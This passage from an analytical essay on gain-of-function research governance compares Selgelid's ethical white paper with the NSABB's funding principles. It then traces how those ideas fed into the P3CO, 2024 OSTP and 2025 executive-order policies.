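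The requirement about safer methods is hard to reject. If a safer study would do just as much good, the riskier one has no extra benefit to offset its extra risk, so Selgelid's argument about offsetting strengths does not apply. He nearly accepts the requirement himself, finding it plausible that, other things being equal, risky research should not go ahead if safer research would do equally well. A later report from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists follows the WHO in treating the safer study as obligatory in such cases. Selgelid can still reply that reviewers will rarely be certain that two studies are equally beneficial.

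His objection is stronger against the requirement that benefits exceed risks. Reviewers with different attitudes to risk can disagree about whether a study meets it, even when they agree on all the facts.

### Two imagined proposals

Selgelid assigns no scores or weights, but an invented example shows how the choice between two proposals can depend on them. Proposal A addresses a vital question, but its risks would be hard to manage. Proposal B addresses a less important question, but its risks would be much easier to manage. Each proposal is scored out of ten on each of these two principles, and both do equally well on the other six.

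| | Importance | Manageability | Total with weights of 0.7 for importance and 0.3 for manageability | Total with the weights reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | 9 | 3 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Proposal B | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 7.1 |

A scores higher if importance has more than about 56% of the weight, and otherwise B scores at least as high. Two officials who agree on every score could therefore still fund different studies if they weight importance differently.

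One proposal ranks above another, whatever weights the principles are given, only if it is at least as good on all eight, which will be uncommon. If each principle were equally likely to favour either proposal, independently of the others, one proposal would lead on all eight in one comparison out of 128.

A necessary condition, such as a score of at least 4 for manageability, would settle the example more simply, because A would fail under any weights. But somebody would have to choose 4 rather than 3, and that choice would decide the outcome just as the weights do.

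### Leaving hard cases to the public

Selgelid admits that his framework is not an algorithm, and doubts that any algorithm for judging GOF research would be justifiable, realistic or desirable. An algorithm that only sorted studies into acceptable and unacceptable would hide how acceptable each one was. His framework provides clear guidance on studies that do well on all eight principles or badly on all of them. For those in between, officials must use their judgment and try to reflect the public's values, and he accepts that there may be no clear right answer.

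This is a reasonable view of ethics, but it limits how much the framework can help. People can reject a pointless and dangerous experiment without eight principles. The controversial studies are those that address an important question but could also cause a catastrophe.

The public's values can guide general policy. A government could ask citizens how much risk of catastrophe they would accept for a given benefit, and reviewers could apply the answer to many proposals. Consulting the public on every grant would be slow and might reveal dangerous details. The government would also have to turn divided opinions into a single policy. If half the public favoured each set of weights in the example, B would narrowly win on average, by 6.5 to 6.0, although half the public preferred A.

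Officials would also need to decide which opinions to count. The bioethicist Jonathan Moreno told the January session that rationality plays only a modest role in how people assess risks, and he added in slides published by the NSABB that fears of terrorism are easy to stimulate. Selgelid would look for the values people hold on reflection and set aside those that result from cognitive bias, but the two can be hard to tell apart. For example, many people might think a pandemic from a government-funded laboratory is worse than a natural one that killed just as many. This could be a bias against artificial things, or a sound moral judgment that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Selgelid listed causing and preventing harm among the hard questions about values in his September 2015 slides, but none of his eight principles addresses the distinction, and his H5N1 calculation treats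 all deaths alike.

John Kadvany, the decision science consultant on the panel, recommended breaking such decisions into parts. Officials would begin with the outcomes they care about, such as deaths, economic losses and new scientific knowledge. They would then identify the models, data and experts relevant to each outcome, and finally compare options such as safer laboratory designs or better preparation for outbreaks. This could show whether two officials disagree about the facts or about what matters, which a single overall judgment might hide.

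According to the NSABB, Kadvany also suggested that near-term benefits to science might be easier to consider than public health benefits many years away. Officials might then give too much weight to what they can easily measure. Researchers would gain from that, while everyone else would still bear the risk of an accident.

### Criticism of the white paper and of the policy

Only one of the four panellists, Fidler, criticised the white paper directly. The others mostly discussed how the government should make decisions about GOF research. Published criticism of the white paper appears to be scarce, and later writers have been more interested in the policies the government adopted.

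*Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* (Evans, 2018) mentions the white paper only as an ethical analysis that the NSABB cited. It criticizes P3CO, the 2017 US review policy that followed the funding pause. P3CO allows an experiment only if no feasible method could address "the same question" as effectively with less risk.

Evans argues that this test excludes almost nothing, because a change of method usually changes the question. The ferret experiments identified exact mutations in particular strains of H5N1. Safer research might instead show which kinds of mutation are likely across many influenza viruses. Because that answers a different question, it would not count as an alternative under P3CO, even if it were more useful for surveillance. Evans thinks reviewers should consider any research that serves the same purpose. He notes that Gryphon found GOF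 research uniquely useful for only 9 of 24 scientific and public health goals for influenza, and 3 of 13 for coronaviruses.

He also argues that it isn't enough for a study's benefits to exceed its risks, since another study might be better. In his example, a GOF experiment has a 90% chance of saving 10 million people and a 0.01% chance of causing a pandemic that kills a billion. On average, it saves a net 8.9 million lives. An alternative has a 90% chance of saving 9.9 million people and a 0.01% chance of killing 10 million. It saves a net 8.909 million lives on average, 9,000 more than the first experiment, and its worst outcome would kill a hundredth as many people.

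Although Evans does not apply this argument to Selgelid, it reveals a weakness in the eight principles. Selgelid's minimisation principle is broader than the P3CO test, because officials must consider whether safer research would be equally beneficial for the public health problem. But Evans's alternative would save slightly fewer people if it succeeded, so it is not equally beneficial, and the principle gives officials no reason to prefer it. Proportionality doesn't clearly help either, because it is a test of whether each study's benefits outweigh its own risks. Officials would have to notice the better option when they made their overall judgment.

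Evans recommends that the government fund comparisons of GOF studies with their alternatives and build up a kind of "case law" about which experiments are justified. This would suit Selgelid's framework well, because Selgelid never applies all eight principles to a real proposal, so readers can't tell how he would balance them. A public record of decisions, with sensitive details removed, would show how much weight reviewers gave each principle and let others challenge their judgments.

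## How much of the analysis entered US policy?

When Selgelid presented his eight principles to the NSABB in January 2016, he called them desirable properties rather than necessary conditions, according to the NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2016). Four months later the board's working group proposed eight funding principles of its own and wanted the government to fund only research that satisfied all of them. The P3CO policy of 2017 followed the board's version. Many of Selgelid's concerns appear in both the board's principles and the policy, but most of these concerns also appear in older sources, and the board credited him with little.

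### What the NSABB credited to Selgelid

The NSABB gave two accounts of how it used the white paper. According to its *Meeting Summary* (2016) for 24 May, Selgelid's analysis and consultations with ethicists informed the working group's choice of core values. The board gave him a smaller role in the draft report it discussed that day. There it traced its values to the Belmont Report and to writing on public health ethics, emerging technologies and dual-use research, then mentioned that Selgelid described additional values and ways of making decisions.

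Six of the board's values concern the research itself: avoiding harm (non-maleficence), doing good (beneficence), social justice, respect for persons, scientific freedom, and responsible stewardship, which means concern for future generations and the environment. Three more concern how officials decide: public participation, accountability and transparency. All nine were in the NSABB's working paper of December 2015. Selgelid could still have influenced them, because the working group was already receiving his reports. But the working group quoted the presidential bioethics commission's 2010 report to explain four of the values, and three share their names with the Belmont Report's principles.

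Selgelid also used both reports, so he and the working group could have agreed independently. For example, he and the group both suggest representative or democratic decisions in place of individual consent, but anyone who applied the Belmont Report to pandemics would need a substitute for individual consent.

The evidence of influence is stronger for the decision rules, because the working group cited him when discussing them. In December it described maximax, maximin, expected utility and precaution, and referred readers to his paper for these and other strategies. It also shared his main objection to maximin and his practical objection to expected utility. But both objections are standard, and on the precautionary principle the working group cited books by the ethicists David Resnik and Christian Munthe.

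By May the working group had dropped the reference to Selgelid from this passage and explained which strategies it had used. A threshold determined which studies needed extra review. The comparison of risks and benefits reflected expected utility, although the NSABB thought a strict calculation was probably impossible. The requirements for safer methods and safe laboratories were based on precaution. Selgelid had kept maximin, maximax and expected utility as competing goals for officials to weigh in each case, but the working group used different strategies for different parts of the policy so that reviewers would not have to choose between them every time.

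### Comparing the two lists

The table pairs each of Selgelid's principles with the nearest proposal in the NSABB's draft report of May 2016. The last three rows list funding conditions that have no close counterpart among his principles.

| Selgelid's principle | Nearest NSABB proposal | Its role in the NSABB's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Research imperative | Peer reviewers find that the study has scientific merit and high impact | Funding condition |
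| Proportionality | The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks | Funding condition |
| Minimisation of risks | No feasible, equally effective method answers the same question with less risk | Funding condition |
| Manageability of risks | The laboratory can work safely and respond quickly to accidents | Funding condition |
| Justice | Reviewers consider justice, among other values, when they judge whether the study is ethically justifiable | Part of a funding condition |
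| Good governance (democracy) | An outside advisory body examines the policy and engages the public | Separate recommendation |
| Evidence | The government considers collecting data on laboratory accidents and revises its policy as it learns | Separate recommendation |
| International outlook and engagement | The government discusses oversight with other countries | Separate recommendation |
| None | The pathogen could arise by natural processes | Funding condition |
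| None | The researchers expect to share their results broadly | Funding condition |
| None | The type of funding allows continuing oversight | Funding condition |

Most of the board's conditions are older than the white paper, so the matches near the top are less impressive than they look. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) shows that the NSABB modelled its review on the framework the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued for H5N1 research in 2013. Gerald Epstein was coordinating the government's policy on GOF research in 2016, so he knows this history first-hand, and some of it is his own work.

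The 2013 framework had seven mandatory criteria, which already required that no feasible safer method could answer the question, that the researchers could manage the risks, and that the virus could evolve naturally. According to Epstein, the NSABB added an explicit requirement that the benefits justify the risks, which the 2013 framework had mentioned only in its accompanying text, and a new requirement that the research be ethically justifiable.

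One of the NSABB's changes moved policy further from Selgelid's analysis. In 2013 HHS required the research question to be highly significant for public health, which is close to his research imperative. The NSABB accepted either a public health need or a valuable scientific question, so a study could meet this condition even if its results mattered mainly to virologists.

The working group's December paper omitted the condition about natural evolution, but the group restored it in May. Epstein considers it the most important condition. If a pathogen would probably never exist outside the laboratory, research on it creates a danger and protects people from almost nothing except that danger. Selgelid has no such principle, though a study of this kind would do badly on his principles of importance and proportionality.

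Manageability appears mostly in another part of the scheme, the definition of GOF research of concern. The NSABB defined this as work likely to produce a highly virulent pathogen that is also capable of "wide and uncontrollable spread", which officials could do little to stop beyond isolation and quarantine. Every study that reaches the reviewers therefore poses risks that are hard to manage in Selgelid's sense. On manageability, the reviewers only have to judge whether the laboratory can prevent an accident and respond to one.

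On justice, the board, like Selgelid, wanted risks and benefits to be shared fairly worldwide. It did not adopt his proposal that governments compensate people harmed by the research.

The recommendation on international dialogue was new in May. The December paper had mentioned global engagement in a finding but made no separate recommendation about it. In between, Fidler criticised the draft on this point, and the March symposium discussed international issues at length. The change is easier to connect with Fidler's criticism and the symposium than with the white paper.

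### Conditions with degrees inside them

Selgelid had already objected to sharp lines during the public comments in January, when he said the board should place research on a spectrum from most to least concerning rather than divide it into research of concern and everything else. Policy responses could then vary with the risk. According to the NSABB, the NIH virologist Kanta Subbarao also asked for a spectrum, and Christopher Park of the State Department warned that the category could lead to arbitrary binary distinctions.

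The board kept the two categories but revised the criteria separating them. In December a pathogen had to be highly transmissible, highly virulent and likely to resist control measures. Relman argued in January that if an experiment made a pathogen more transmissible, its resistance to existing measures was irrelevant. By May the working group had dropped resistance as a separate requirement but still considered it when judging whether a pathogen could spread uncontrollably.

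The NSABB wanted "a high degree of confidence" that studies above the line would satisfy every principle. If, for example, a laboratory with no record of safe work proposed an exceptionally valuable study, the government would have to refuse under the board's scheme until the laboratory had shown that it could do the work safely, whereas under Selgelid's approach officials could decide that the study's value made up for some of the weakness in safety.

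But the NSABB's conditions leave plenty of room for judgment. One of them uses Selgelid's sliding scale, since the board explained that a study with high risks should also have high potential benefits. The last condition is that a study be ethically justifiable, which the board described as a reminder to consider broader ethical values that the other seven might not cover. Meeting it depends on six values that can conflict, and the board gave no rule for ranking them. Reviewers could therefore refuse a study for failing a single condition, but they would still have to do much of the balancing Selgelid describes to decide whether it had failed.

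The board also declined to list forbidden experiments, although it concluded that some studies should not take place. It thought general principles would last longer, because a new disease can make a study more useful and a new treatment can make it less dangerous. Selgelid had made a similar point about manageability.

### A public advisory body

The NSABB's second recommendation was for an outside advisory body, designed for transparency and public engagement, to help evaluate the government's oversight policy. This looks similar to Selgelid's idea of a public forum modelled on the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee.

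The committee that Selgelid took as his model discussed individual studies, whereas the body that the NSABB proposed would look back at how officials had reached their decisions and suggest improvements to the process. A panel within the government would review the research proposals themselves. It would include experts in bioethics, law, public health and national security, but the public would not take part.

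The board's explanation also suggests that the recommendation had a source other than Selgelid. The NSABB said it added the recommendation after the National Academies' second symposium, where participants had discussed what a federal advisory committee might do. His paper could have prompted some of that discussion, but the board did not say so. In May it did compare its policy with the history of recombinant DNA research, but for a different purpose. It wanted the government to revise the rules as knowledge grew, as it had done with the recombinant DNA guidelines.

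There were practical reasons to keep individual reviews private. Kawaoka told the January meeting that HHS had reviewed one of his H5N1 proposals under the 2013 framework and had accepted it except for certain experiments. He doubted that officials could hold such a review in public without exposing sensitive information. Selgelid had the same worry about what he had proposed.

The reviewers' independence matters more when the review is private. Kenneth Berns, one of the working group's two chairs, acknowledged in January that the NIH has a vested interest in GOF research because it funds the work, and asked who else should oversee it. Charo suggested that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) could bring people together before officials made funding decisions. The working group chose a review one level above the funding agency. For an NIH grant, that meant HHS, the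 NIH's parent department, so the reviewers would be only partly independent of the funder.

### From the NSABB to P3CO

On 9 January 2017, OSTP issued its P3CO guidance on how each department should set up reviews that would allow the paused funding to resume. Epstein reports that the guidance closely followed the NSABB's proposals, including the two-part definition of the pathogens that required review, but avoided the phrase "gain of function" because people used the term so loosely.

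OSTP loosened two of the NSABB's conditions. The NSABB had required that a pathogen be able to arise naturally. OSTP required only that reviewers could reasonably judge it "a credible source of a potential future human pandemic", since a pandemic might also begin with a pathogen that had not evolved in nature. The NSABB had also wanted researchers to share their results broadly, but OSTP required them to communicate their results responsibly, because openness could sometimes help someone misuse the work.

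The guidance kept the requirement that a project be ethically justifiable. It named non-maleficence, beneficence, justice, respect for persons, scientific freedom and responsible stewardship as values for reviewers to consider. The working group's paper of December 2015 had listed the same six in the same order. If any part of the white paper reached federal policy, it was most likely through these values, but that inference depends on the board's brief statement that Selgelid's analysis had informed its values. The guidance's list omits public participation, accountability and transparency, the three values closest to his democracy principle.

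Epstein's history gives little support for a larger influence. He writes that the deliberative process consisted of Gryphon's assessment, the NSABB's study and two symposia, and that the policy also drew on public comments. His description does not include the commissioned ethical analysis.

HHS adopted its own P3CO framework in December 2017 and ended the pause for its research. The framework's wording was closer to Selgelid's position than OSTP's had been, perhaps by accident. OSTP had said reviews should establish that a project satisfies all the principles, while HHS said its reviewers would "consider" the eight criteria along with other relevant factors. Epstein thinks this could allow reviewers to trade one criterion against another, as Selgelid wanted, but he says nobody knows whether the wording affected any decision.

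### Four reviews in seven years

HHS reviewed only four proposals under the framework. It approved two in 2018, after changes that increased their potential benefits and reduced their risks. For a third, submitted in 2019, it funded only the parts that did not involve enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. It rejected the fourth, from 2024. Epstein says the small number of reviews surprised people who had helped write the policy.

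Epstein compares it with a survey of biosafety professionals by Gillum and colleagues. Of the 361 people who answered the question, 63 said that their institutions conducted research that might create such pathogens. That count may be inflated because some of them worked at the same institution and others misunderstood the definition. If it isn't, most of the relevant research was escaping review. Epstein finds neither possibility reassuring.

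The ethical criterion could be applied in a review only if someone first decided that the project needed review. The NIH decided that its grant for coronavirus research involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology was not subject to the funding pause, and later that the renewed grant did not need P3CO review. It did require the work to stop if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Epstein thinks the NIH was entitled to make this judgment because the definition left so much to interpretation. But the NIH was both funding the research and deciding whether anyone outside the agency would review it. Selgelid thought public trust depended on open decisions that reflect citizens' values, so by his standard this would be a weakness even if the NIH had judged correctly.

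The secrecy of the reviews was also a problem. In January 2016, before P3CO existed, Relman had complained that institutions both funded and conducted this research and that their decisions lacked transparency. In January 2020 the government asked the NSABB how to balance security with openness about such research, but the COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the work. The board's 2023 report called for more transparency in P3CO reviews. The outcomes of the four reviews do not show how HHS weighed justice against scientific freedom or what it thought the public would accept, so outsiders could not tell whether the ethical criterion had changed a decision.

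### Ethical criteria after COVID-19

In December 2022 Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act, which required OSTP to establish or update a government-wide policy for research on enhanced pathogens. The policy had to account for ethical considerations and make more information public where security allowed. This gave ethics and transparency a legal basis that the 2017 guidance lacked, but the law did not specify which ethical considerations the policy should cover.

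The NSABB's 2023 review mostly concerned which studies needed oversight. COVID-19 had shown that a highly transmissible virus could do enormous damage without being highly virulent. The board therefore recommended reviewing studies involving pathogens that were moderately or highly transmissible and moderately or highly virulent. It also wanted to remove the exemptions that OSTP had granted in 2017 to surveillance and vaccine work. It proposed only minor changes to the list of principles, rewording two of them.

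OSTP published a new policy in May 2024. It kept the requirement that research be ethically justifiable, with the same six values, and stated that research "will satisfy" the criteria. This wording removed the ambiguity in the HHS framework that might have let reviewers treat the criteria as matters of degree. According to Epstein, however, the criteria became less prominent, moving from a major section of their own to an unlabelled list among the duties of funding agencies.

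OSTP also dropped the condition that a pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic, which Epstein finds hard to explain. Research still had to have benefits that justified its risks, but he fears scientists could now argue that basic knowledge about an implausible pathogen might someday justify almost any danger. Selgelid's research imperative would have made that argument harder to win, because it ties a study's importance to public health needs. The 2024 policy required only that reviewers find the research scientifically sound and of merit.

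The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defined partly by whether the work could have significant consequences for society. *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research* explained that December that the order made institutional biosafety committees central to identifying and reporting such research. The paper proposed a layered review to help assess the consequences for society. Patricia Delarosa and her two co-authors had experience of the earlier federal review boards, which included a bioethicist.

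The order thus made the pause depend partly on a value judgment about how significant a consequence is, and left much of that judgment to committees at the institutions that want to do the research. The NSABB had noted in 2016 that these committees differ in ability and expertise, and Imperiale had told the board that federal oversight was necessary because institutions might not be able to assess such complex work. Under the arrangements of December 2025, a committee could decide that the consequences were not significant enough to report, and could do so before any federal reviewer or member of the public outside the institution had considered the question.
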